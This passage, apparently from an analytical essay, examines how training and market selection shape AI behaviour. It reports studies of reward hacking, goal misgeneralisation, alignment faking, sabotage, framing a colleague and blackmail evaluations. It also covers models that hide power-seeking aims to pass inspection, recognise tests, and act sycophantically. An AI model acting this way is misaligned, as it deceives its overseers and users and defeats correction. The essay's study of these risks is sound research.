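| Llama 3.2 3B | 31 → 65 | 35 → 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46 → 92 | 44 → 0 |
| Wrong answers instead of refusals | 40 → 65 | 40 → 15 |
| Two different sets of questions, no labels | 17 → 34 | 37 → 0 |
| Policies that reason in English or Chinese | 38 → 87 | 55 → 11 |

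In the last version, the policies had no names. One reasoned in English and answered only under label A, while the other reasoned in Chinese and answered only under label B. Training rewarded correct answers under label B, regardless of the language of the reasoning. Yet the share of Chinese reasoning under label A rose from 40 to 95 per cent, and most of the correct answers under that label disappeared along with the English reasoning.

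Two larger experiments imitate shifts that developers might face. One used six labels, A to F, and twenty policies, each of which answered under a different set of three labels and refused under the other three. Training on A, D and F selected the policy that answered under those three labels. Accuracy rose to roughly 60 per cent under them and fell to zero under B, C and E.

The other used years as labels. Under each of three policies, a model would answer questions marked up to a cut-off year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refuse later ones. At first the model followed the 2024 policy 78 per cent of the time. Training on questions marked 2025 moved it to the 2025 policy (81 per cent), and further training on questions marked 2026 moved it to the 2026 policy (96 per cent). Each round raised accuracy on questions marked with the year it covered, but accuracy on questions marked 2027 stayed at zero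 throughout.

The researchers had built these failures in. No policy in the mixture answered under both labels, under all six, or in 2027, so selection could not favour one that did. Suppose the model had instead started with 45 per cent Alice, 45 per cent Bob and 10 per cent "Carol", a more general policy who answers under both labels. In training on label A, Carol gets exactly the same reward as Alice. Under the replicator equation the two keep their ratio, so Carol has about 18 per cent when Bob is down to 1 per cent. The ordinary gradient favours the more common of two equally rewarded policies, and in the toy model of separate scores it leaves Carol with only 3 per cent. Training on both labels would have favoured Carol over both Alice and Bob.

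Barzdukas and colleagues say their construction is deliberately simple and may not resemble natural failures. It mostly relies on small models, explicit labels and policies that are easy to recognize. They could relax each of these features separately but found it hard to relax them together. The experiments therefore show that training can raise a model's score while destroying its performance elsewhere, but not how often this happens when nobody arranges it.

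### Running past the coin

An older experiment produced a similar failure that no one had planted in the network. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging obstacles skilfully.

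Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent shows it if it earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue something other than the intended reward. An agent that simply fell into a pit would show a failure of capability instead. Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions, neither of which is rare. The training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some proxy, such as the end of the level, must coincide with the reward in training but not later.

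How often the agent collects the coin is a poor measure of whether it is seeking the coin, because coins often lie in its path. In a later check, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent picked up 59 per cent of randomly placed coins, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent.

The reward can't determine which proxy an agent will follow, because all the proxies receive the same reward in training. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that their own maze agents usually followed shape more than colour.

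Brown and Young trained 108 agents to seek one coloured shape, or one and then another, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. The agents behaved consistently even with objects they had never seen. Scores given to the objects based on some of an agent's choices correctly predict which object it prefers in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences also depended on the order of training. An agent that had first learned to seek crosses still valued them after a second round of training with a different goal. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about what was new in the second goal.

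Brown and Young could predict much of this with a small model of how a few preferences change during training. Their model takes an agent's whole training history as its input. Agents with the same last goal often differed, and an economist who forecast from the final reward alone would miss those differences.

Language models can learn an equally accidental rule. For *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on them with GRPO. In one version, the right answer was always option A. The rewards were all correct, unlike those given to programs that pass faulty tests. After training on this version, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights chose A on 99 per cent of test questions with shuffled options and got 26 per cent right.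 When trained on shuffled options instead, the same model got 67 per cent right.

Some models worked out the right number and then chose A anyway. In a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, this happened on 66 per cent of questions according to a second language model that judged the reasoning, but on only 19 per cent according to a check that looked for the right number. It is therefore unclear how common this was. The habit also spread to unrelated subjects. On 50 questions in biology, logic and other fields, the 1.5-billion-weight model chose A 77 per cent of the time on average, compared with 27 per cent after training on shuffled options. But larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems under the same reward. They could already do the mathematics, so they may have had less to gain from the shortcut.

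Released models pick up such patterns too. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces unintended habits in several models, such as contradicting true statements, to the make-up of their training data. Developers combine this data from many sources, each with its own purpose, and may never examine the whole.

### Traits that come along with success

A trait can also spread without adding to a firm's profits, if it happens to accompany one that does. Suppose that of the three bakeries with growth factors of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, only the third closes on Mondays. The share of the town's capital held by bakeries that close on Mondays then rises from 20 to 68 per cent in ten years, even if the third bakery's growth is due entirely to its bread.

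OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality at the time, which accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions. The reward meant to encourage this playful style also tended to favour answers that mentioned the creatures. Training applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. Later training data included some of the model's answers, which probably reinforced the habit.

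OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered the data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it also mentioned goblins unusually often.

Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found a more serious case. Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated ones. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Anthropic told models about some reward hacks, either in the prompt or through invented documents in earlier training, and then trained them by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the hacks worked. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, reports that the models that learned to hack also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged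 work and pretended to share their developers' aims.

Anthropic found three remedies: preventing the hacks, adding varied safety training, and "inoculation prompting", or telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable. The last poses the biggest problem for predicting a model's behavior from its reward, because an inoculated model uses the same hacks and gets the same reward but behaves much better elsewhere.

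Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced this with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which an honest solution could not pass. Models that learned to hack became more misaligned on evaluations such as a chance to blackmail someone, while inoculated models scored about the same as models that had never hacked. The researchers then tried to give the model the same reassurance beforehand, through about 56,000 invented documents that present reward hacking as useful to developers. The model adopted this view and defended it when challenged, but after learning to hack it was more misaligned than the models that had received no reassurance.

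Other researchers have found much less spread. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI reports that models trained to hack coding tests scored zero on its main test of misalignment. Golechha and colleagues produced reward hacking in most of their runs with four open models. In the runs they list, the average rate of misalignment across their tests ranged from about 2 to 15 per cent. That average depended heavily on one test, in which a trading assistant can frame a human colleague to expand its own role. One model did so in 71 per cent of trials and another never did. In two of the four models, the invented documents had already raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, so hacking can't account for all of their misalignment.

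Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents and let Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b discover the hacks on a wide range of coding tasks. The trained models also cheated more on new tasks, including a chess match against a strong program, but showed almost no other misbehaviour. Telling the model during training that hacking is evil, so that it would have to disobey to hack, made no difference. Both models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them on bad examples directly. Their best guess is that reinforcement learning had taught the models a set of tricks without changing their character. They also think that documents may matter because they present reward hacking as a single trait, which the model may associate with a malicious character. They can't rule out that their training was too weak.

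In these experiments, the reward was a good predictor of whether a model would learn to hack. The other behaviors a model learned along with hacking depended on the model itself, the text about hacking it was trained on, and how the prompt described hacking. All three can vary while the reward stays the same.

### Whether broader training closes the gap

A developer might reply that all these examples come from narrow training. If the coin had sometimes been elsewhere, running to the right would have earned less reward. Langosco and colleagues tried this and found that goal misgeneralisation fell sharply when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of each level.

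It is surprising that so little variety was enough, because an agent that ignores the coin loses very little reward. It still picks up about 55 per cent of the randomly placed coins by running into them. If such levels make up 2 per cent of training, it loses 0.02 × 0.45 = 0.009 of the available reward. Selection that stops a little early could easily fail to remove such an agent. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, agents trained to find cheese in the upper right corner kept using that location as a guide even when the cheese could be anywhere in a fairly large area around it.

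One remedy is to train for the worst case instead of the average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines the objective as minimising the agent's largest regret in any environment, where regret is how far the agent falls short of the best possible result. Rare levels where the agent runs past the coin then count as much as common ones. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret. In its experiments, existing methods that choose training levels by regret did better than random variation, though they did not always find the ideal policy.

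Variety only helps if the network can't tell the situations apart and treat each one differently. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of ordinary helpful conversation and insecure program code, which makes models broadly misaligned. Even with 90 per cent insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but this rose to 25 per cent when the prompt asked for answers in the form of program code. In another experiment, a model trained on poisonous fish recipes among other, harmless recipes misbehaved only when a question involved fish or the sea. These models learned from fixed examples, and the effect may be weaker with reinforcement learning. But Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built the same kind of network, with both behaviours and a cue to choose between them.

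Inoculation similarly leaves behind a tendency to behave badly in some contexts. Dubiński and colleagues found that sentences resembling the inoculation prompt can bring the bad behaviour back, even when they mean the opposite. The effect was weaker when the model trained on its own answers or on worked reasoning.

Broad training may also favour general motives over collections of narrow ones. But motives that fit the reward equally well can still produce different behaviour in use. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris expect that a reward-seeking model would probably keep following whatever pressures it finds after release. Its behaviour would then depend on whether it thinks it is still being graded.

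### Training during deployment

Developers can also keep training the model on the tasks that people bring to it, so that selection continues as it does in a market. Barzdukas and colleagues discuss a proposal of this kind by Vivek Hebbar under the name "online training", and their experiment with years tested it. Each update arrived after the shift it was meant to correct, so a model that treated the latest year as different always had another year in which to fail.

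This failure occurs only if the network has a rule about dates and updates change only the date in it. If every update also weakened the rule, the gap would shrink over time, but every policy in the experiment had such a rule, so the result can't show which is more likely. Markets also adjust late. A bakery that still bakes 100 loaves after flour becomes more expensive loses money before it closes, though its customers still get bread in the meantime. This delay is tolerable for most products, but if a model does serious harm the first time it encounters a new situation, any update comes too late to prevent that harm.

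Further training also corrects a model's behaviour better in some situations than in others. Mishra and colleagues trained their biased models for 200 more steps with shuffled options. The 3-billion-weight Qwen model almost entirely stopped contradicting its own reasoning, but two runs of the 1.5-billion-weight model still chose A about 84 per cent of the time on unrelated subjects. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. It passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt looked like a programming task. These results fit Brown and Young's finding that early goals outlast later training.

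Updates work best when they cover the situation that went wrong. *Chunky Post-Training* reduced a model's habit of contradicting true statements either by removing the examples that had taught it or by adding examples in which the model accepts true statements. OpenAI could act against the goblins because users and employees noticed them. In a market, by contrast, a badly run bakery loses money even if nobody notices that it is badly run. Online training needs a grade for each answer, and in ordinary use there is often no program to check the answer and no one who knows the right one.

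### What has to match

One can state fairly exactly when a good score in training guarantees a good score in use. For each situation $x$, let $\ell(x)$ be the model's shortfall, the difference between the best average reward anyone could get there and the model's own. Let $p(x)$ be how often the situation occurs in training and $q(x)$ how often it occurs in use. If no situation is more than $C$ times as common in use as in training, then

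$$\sum_x q(x)\,\ell(x) \;\le\; C \sum_x p(x)\,\ell(x)$$

because a shortfall is never negative. Suppose that 2 per cent of training levels have randomly placed coins and that in use all of them do. Then $C$ is 50. An agent that falls short by 0.001 on average in training can fall short by at most 0.05 in use, so it must be collecting nearly all the coins. An agent that falls short by 0.009 could lose 0.45, which is what ignoring the coins costs.

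The guarantee holds only if the description of a situation includes everything that the network can detect and respond to. For the model that had learned to be Alice or Bob, the same question under another label was a different situation. Since label B never occurred in the reinforcement learning, no finite $C$ exists and the guarantee is vacuous. The same is true when a question is marked with a future year, or carries any other sign that a model could use to tell real use from a test.

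The guarantee also requires the scoring rule to stay the same. If users want working programs but training rewarded passed tests, a small shortfall in training limits only how many tests the model's programs would fail. The guarantee doesn't cover behavior that the reward left out, so a model could match the best possible score in every situation and still mention goblins or treat a colleague badly wherever doing so didn't affect its score.

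These conditions are sufficient, but networks often do well without them. The agent that had seen coins only in the last fifth of a level found them everywhere else too. No one could have predicted this from its reward alone, because an agent that looked for coins only in the last fifth would have earned just as much in training. To tell the two agents apart, one needs to know something about the network itself or test it in the new situation.

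## Selection among released models and products

Selection still acts on a whole model after its weights stop changing. Before release, its developers decide whether to ship it, retrain it or drop it. After release, customers help determine whether it earns enough to stay in service. A high training reward doesn't guarantee that a model will be released or kept in service, because the model can fail an inspection, or pass every inspection and still lose money.

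### How developers choose which models to release

Companies usually train a model more than once before releasing it. They run tests, talk to the model, read its written reasoning and sometimes examine its internal computations. If they dislike what they find, they change the training and try again. Mallen and Shlegeris's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats this iteration as a further source of selection, with its own criterion.

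That criterion often conflicts with the training reward. Developers who notice that a model passed a faulty test by cheating may reject it for the behaviour that training strengthened.

Inspection is less effective against a model that aims to be released, because behaving well whenever it detects a likely test serves that aim. Suppose that of 100 candidate models, 80 behave as intended, 15 cheat out of habit, and 5 have a hidden aim of gaining power after release. Inspection rejects 80 per cent of the habitual cheats, 20 per cent of the models with hidden aims, and none of the good models. That leaves 80 good models, 3 habitual cheats and 4 models with hidden aims. The share of bad models falls from 20 to 8 per cent, but models with hidden aims rise from a quarter of the bad models to more than half. The size of this effect in practice depends on how well such models can hide their aims.

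Repeating an inspection also weakens it. If a bad model passes a test by luck one time in ten, and developers try 20 equally bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is 88 per cent. Developers may also train on material that closely resembles the test, which teaches the model to behave well in tests or to recognise them. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

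Examining a model's computations might avoid part of this problem, because a cognitive pattern that can produce reassuring answers may be unable to control how it appears in individual computations. But the methods for reading those computations can fail even without such control. If developers train a model until a detector no longer finds bad motives, training may have changed only the features the detector responded to.

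### When user approval becomes part of the reward

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, and it also endorsed their doubts, anger and rash plans. OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and that this and other changes together had weakened an older reward that kept flattery in check.

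OpenAI's usual evaluations had looked good, and users in a trial had liked the update. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The trial was unlikely to catch the sycophancy because, like the new reward, it measured whether people liked the answers. Developers can correct a reward through iteration only when they check for something the reward left out.

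In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied the effects of training models on an audience's approval. Two open models with eight billion weights each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each task had 1,024 items for training and 1,024 others for evaluation.

The model wrote two messages for every item. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, then simulated twenty people with different biographies, who each commented on both messages and chose one. The simpler of two training methods trained the model to imitate the message that the majority preferred, including the reasoning it had written beforehand. The other method, called text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful, and GPT-4o judged whether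 the models followed it.

The table gives the results for text feedback. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's, so 50 per cent means no gain.

| Behaviour | Model | Win rate after training | Messages with the behaviour, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
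| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | Qwen | 53.0% | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | Qwen | 50 + 7.5% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

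Nine of the ten rates went up. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. In a post about a bombing, it changed "at least 78" deaths to 80.

The paper's abstract reports these changes as relative increases, which makes some of them sound larger than they are. It puts a 6.3 per cent gain in sales next to a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods, and the 14 per cent rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. Its election figures come from two different models. The strongest result is Qwen's disinformation on social media, which rose from about 17 posts to 49.

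El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Populist rhetoric and misrepresentation rose again, by 19 and 18 per cent on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. So training on approval seems to increase exaggeration fairly reliably, while its effect on outright falsehood depends on the audience.

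Real people shared some of the simulated audience's preferences. When asked which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy, they chose the trained Llama model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent). This supports using simulated customers to predict first impressions. But these people only judged descriptions and did not buy anything. A customer who orders a silicone case and receives a plastic one can return it and leave a bad review, and the training included no equivalent of either response.

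The experiment therefore tests a reward that firms might choose under competition. It does not observe a market, because no seller in it grows, goes out of business or faces a regulator. However, when El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task through OpenAI's paid service, the company's system rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell.

### What one model passes on to the next

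Developers can build on a successful model by training its weights further or by reusing its data, reward functions and tests. They can also add its answers to the next training set, which is probably how some of OpenAI's models kept their habit of mentioning goblins. Competitors can train on those answers too, so a model can influence another company's models even if its developer never shares its weights. Engineers also copy methods from each other's papers, much as Nelson and Winter's firms copied techniques.

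Inheritance through weights is the easiest to trace, because developers who share models publicly often record which model they started from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model, and used these records to draw family trees. A "child" in these trees may be a version with further training, a compressed version that stores the weights less precisely, a small add-on to the parent, or a merger of several models.

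One tree starts with a language model from IBM and contains 147 models over five generations. IBM's model had 18 children, five made by further training and 13 by compression. Only two of the 18, both made by further training, had children of their own, and one had far more descendants than the other. Lewontin's condition that variants differ in reproduction holds here, though the tree alone doesn't show whether the difference came from quality, publicity or luck.

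The researchers then compared related models using the short description that accompanies each one, which lists details such as its task, languages and licence. Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did. But two children of the same parent were, on average, more similar to each other than to the parent, whereas random mutation would produce the opposite.

If a parent model has ten listed traits and each child changes two of them at random, a child shares eight traits with its parent, while two siblings share only about 6.4 on average. If every child changes the same two traits in the same way, siblings share all ten. Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutation in these families is fast and directed.

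The clearest trend is in licences. The licence changed in 15 per cent of about 320,000 links between parent and child models. The 20 most common licences can be ranked, roughly from restrictive commercial terms to permissive ones, so that 84 per cent of the changes move towards the permissive end. Some of these changes may break the parent's terms. Children also list fewer languages than their parents, usually keeping English, and their documentation is about half as long.

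Laufer and colleagues suggest that such trends reflect pressures from the market or from developers' habits. In the Price equation, counts of changed licences belong to the second term, which covers change within a line of descent, not the selection term. A permissive licence could become common because the people who adapt models prefer it, even if models that carry it leave no more descendants than others. Finding selection in the narrower sense would require comparing how many descendants models leave under each licence.

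The data also cover models' labels more than their behaviour. A developer can change a model's licence without changing its weights, and a model may still understand French after its description stops mentioning French. The study is good evidence that people steer how models change from one generation to the next, but it doesn't show whether the models are becoming more honest or more reckless.

Selection can also occur while a released model's weights stay frozen, if its copies share a memory. For example, every copy of a customer service agent might read and add to the same file of notes. A note that leads agents to write similar notes will spread, whether or not it helps customers. Mallen and Shlegeris call this cultural selection and think that such pressures help to explain episodes such as the "MechaHitler" persona of xAI's chatbot Grok. The training reward would poorly predict which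 notes spread, because nobody graded them.

### Customers, money and exit

A provider can lose money on a popular model because it has to pay for the computing behind every answer. If each user costs £1 a month to serve, and 4 per cent of users pay £20 a month, the provider takes in 80p per user and loses 20p. Doubling the number of users doubles the loss. The provider can continue for as long as investors expect the figures to improve, so for a time its survival depends more on the size of its funds than on the quality of its model.

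The person who uses a model may not be the one who pays for it. A company that buys an assistant for its staff may care about price and security, while the staff prefer the one with the most pleasant answers. Their thumbs-up ratings then measure something different from what leads the company to renew the contract.

Market share also depends on how quickly customers switch. Suppose two assistants each have half the market, and one releases a new version that 56.2 per cent of people prefer when they compare the two (the figure from El and Zou's test with real people). If 5 per cent of customers reconsider their choice each month, that assistant's share rises to only about 53 per cent in a year, and it never exceeds 56.2 per cent while tastes stay the same. By contrast, a bakery that reinvests its profits, and whose capital always grows faster than its rival's, eventually holds nearly all of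 their combined capital. A mild customer preference has that effect only if the extra income pays for further improvements that win over more customers.

Exit is harder to define for a model than for a firm. A developer can withdraw a model from sale and keep its weights. If the weights are public, other people can keep running copies after the developer has closed. A retired model may also survive through its data or another model trained on its answers. Anyone who forecasts what will disappear has to specify whether they mean a company, a product, a set of weights or a way of behaving.

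Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, shows the difference. The company behind it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company attributed the filing to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would wind the platform down if it found no suitable buyer. Families had sued the company, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

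*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names a company called Smirks and Pangs as the winning bidder for Character.ai's brand, website, apps and AI models, at more than $32 million. Disney is to pay $20 million for certain legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the intellectual property. Both sales still needed court approval as of 5 December 2026.

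If the court agrees, existing adult users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and the service will continue without interruption. Accounts of users under 18 will not pass to the buyer. The company therefore fails, as Alchian predicted for a firm that cannot cover its costs, but the models it sold remain in use. Two parties will be able to use part of its property at the same time, which they could not do with a machine such as an oven. The bankruptcy gives no direct evidence that customers preferred another product, since the company's explanation begins with its legal troubles.

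### Whether competition favours selfish AI

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition among companies and states will favour selfish AI systems. Boudry and Friederich set out his argument and reply to it in *The Selfish Machine?*. Hendrycks claims that competing AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Among living things, natural selection usually produces selfish organisms, and altruism evolves only under special conditions, such as between relatives or partners who can return a favour. Hendrycks expects that these conditions won't hold between people and very capable AI.

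He also argues that a company that lets an AI system make decisions quickly and without supervision will outdo a rival that checks everything, so companies will hand over more and more decisions. He expects them to pick the most effective systems, and a system that breaks a rule when nobody is watching has more options than one that never does. This pressure can cause deceptive systems to spread even if nobody wants them.

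Boudry and Friederich accept that Lewontin's conditions may hold, but object that the same conditions hold for dogs, which breeders have made gentle and obedient. The conclusion that selection produces selfish creatures comes from cases where nobody chooses which ones reproduce. Hendrycks mentions the difference between natural and artificial selection but considers it of little theoretical importance. That is reasonable when asking whether selection occurs, but the difference affects which traits selection produces.

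They add that technology also differs from animals in other aspects of how it evolves. Companies borrow from competitors, so a design draws on many earlier ones. Engineers make large changes deliberately, because they have some idea of what the changes will do. In biology, selection typically builds complex traits from many small variations passed down separate lines of descent. Borrowing and redesign weaken that process.

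By their definition, an AI system is domesticated as long as people control its reproduction, meaning which systems get built, copied and released. A domesticated system can still be dangerous, since an army could breed AI weapons to kill efficiently, just as people have bred dogs to fight.

The comparison with deliberate breeding fits developers better than customers. Darwin distinguished deliberate breeding from what he called unconscious selection, in which people favour certain animals without intending to change the breed. Customers who pick the assistant that agrees with them do something similar, since their choices can together make later assistants more flattering even though no customer wants that. The short-lived sycophantic version of GPT-4o shows how such preferences can enter training through user ratings.

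The main objection to the domestication reply is that a system that understands how people select it could pretend to be tame. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would pretend only if it already had selfish aims, so deception can't explain where those aims came from. They also say that for selfishness to evolve in a truly Darwinian way, it would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it.

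Boudry and Friederich's answer rebuts the claim that market selection creates selfishness from nothing. It is less reassuring to anyone who expects training to produce selfish aims by accident, since those aims could then pass inspection in a single generation. They acknowledge that deception might end in catastrophe even without natural selection, but they set that possibility aside.

They also take the market argument seriously, and compare AI with aviation and nuclear power. Both industries faced strong competition and became much safer. Passengers care about crashes, regulators set standards, and the courts make negligence expensive. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed failures in the airline's security, and the resulting settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

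Competition does not always erode safety. It did not in these examples because a crash is obvious, investigators can usually find its cause, and the airline pays for it. A slightly misleading sales pitch is much harder to notice, and El and Zou point out that the harm typically falls on the public unless a court holds the company liable. Competition is therefore more likely to improve AI safety where failures are easy to notice and trace, and the company responsible pays for them.

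Boudry and Friederich themselves discuss two further differences. AI has so many uses that regulators can't list every way it might fail, and engineers understand its workings far less well than those of a reactor. Boudry and Friederich reply that people bred crops for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Breeders sometimes got poisonous potatoes, but ignorance of the mechanism did not make their selection blind. The potatoes are still a useful warning, because the poison came along with traits the breeders wanted, even though they had not selected for it.

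Boudry and Friederich accept that Hendrycks's conclusion could follow in one important case, if AI systems "go feral" by starting to copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing power and money. But such systems might plan their successors with foresight, and then their evolution would not be blind either. Mallen and Shlegeris similarly expect that if advanced AI systems do most of the work of designing new ones, their deliberate choices may make any simple selection argument useless.

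### Machines that help to make machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) analyses a case between domestication and running wild. In its model, firms own the machines and decide how much electricity each one gets. But the software on each machine divides the machine's output between consumer goods and new machines, and copies itself onto the new ones. People can unplug a machine but can't edit its software.

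An efficient machine makes exactly one replacement for itself, and the rest of its output is consumer goods. If a copying error produced some machines that each made 1.01 replacements, would prices stop them from spreading?

If buyers can read the software perfectly, prices can stop machines that make too many copies of themselves. The price of these machines falls, so firms no longer profit from giving them enough electricity to multiply. If buyers can't distinguish the machines at all, every machine gets the same electricity, and those with altered software grow by 1 per cent per generation relative to the rest. The efficient economy is then unstable, and the only stable economy is one in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

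The surprising result concerns buyers who can see almost everything. They observe a reading of how many machines the seller's machine made, with an error of at most $a$ in either direction. An efficient machine makes one copy, so every reading up to $1+a$ could come from an efficient machine, and buyers treat it as such. Suppose the worst for the altered machines, that people destroy all the copies whenever the reading exceeds $1+a$. A machine that makes $h$ copies still multiplies by at least

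$$h \times G(1+a-h)$$

per generation, where $G(x)$ is the probability that the error is no more than $x$. The first factor is the machine's advantage in copying, and the second is its chance of escaping detection.

Suppose the probability of an error falls linearly with its size, reaching zero at 0.1. A machine that makes 1.05 copies escapes detection 87.5 per cent of the time, so the formula gives 0.92, which is too low to guarantee that it spreads. A machine that makes 1.01 copies escapes 99.5 per cent of the time and multiplies by at least 1.005 each generation, so it doubles its numbers relative to the efficient machines in about 140 generations. More accurate readings help only against larger deviations, because a small enough one still spreads.

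The theorem therefore holds for any accuracy short of perfection, but it relies on Ely and Szentes's assumption that the errors have a continuous probability density, which makes errors close to the limit extremely rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, the machine that makes 1.01 copies would escape only 95 per cent of the time. The formula would give 0.96, and the proof would no longer show that the efficient economy is unstable.

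The buyers also assume that a machine is efficient whenever an efficient machine could have produced its reading. Buyers who expected occasional faulty copies would pay less for machines with readings near the limit, which would slow the spread of altered machines somewhat. The proof shows only that altered machines can invade the efficient economy. It doesn't show how the economy would get from the first invasion to having no consumer goods, or how many generations that would take.

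Today's AI companies differ from this economy mainly in that their developers edit the software. A developer who found that each generation of models put slightly more effort into building models and slightly less into serving customers could change the next generation. The theorem would apply more closely if AI systems came to do most of the work of building their successors and people checked only the results.

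### Rival models that keep each other honest

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much more hopeful conclusion. In its setup, a user has to make a decision and can consult several AI models that have information she lacks. Each model's provider has its own aims, and no provider's aims have to match hers. The providers first commit to rules for how their models will converse. The user knows these rules when she decides which models to believe.

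The central assumption is that some weighted mixture of the providers' aims comes close to the user's own. If $U_i(a,y)$ is the value that provider $i$ places on action $a$ when the facts are $y$, and $u(a,y)$ is the user's own value, there must be weights $w_i$, none of them negative, and a constant $c$ such that

$$\left|\sum_i w_i\,U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

for every action and every state of the facts. The weights add up to at most 1, and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the mixture may miss.

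Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults models from rival drug companies. Suppose drug A is worth 10 to a patient and drug B is worth 6, and each company adds 5 for its own drug. Company A then values the drugs at 15 and 6, and company B values them at 10 and 11. Company B would like to hide the truth from the doctor. But the two valuations average 12.5 for drug A and 8.5 for drug B. Each average is the patient's benefit plus 2.5, so the companies' biases cancel out.

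Competition helps the user if any single model could teach her her best action, because in a Nash equilibrium each provider must do at least as well as it would by switching to telling her everything. The same is therefore true of the weighted mixture of their payoffs. That mixture is within $\varepsilon$ of the user's own value, so she falls short of her best possible result by at most $2\varepsilon$. In the example, company B can't keep the doctor ignorant, because company A gains by telling her about drug A.

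Collina and colleagues prove two more versions. The first covers a user who reports her beliefs honestly and chooses good actions more often than bad ones, but doesn't always pick the best. It assumes a perfectly aligned model could teach her roughly how good each action is. In the second, the user tests every model and then uses only the one that serves her best, much as a company might sign a contract after a trial period. This version needs no assumption about who knows what, but the user must be able to measure how well each model would serve her.

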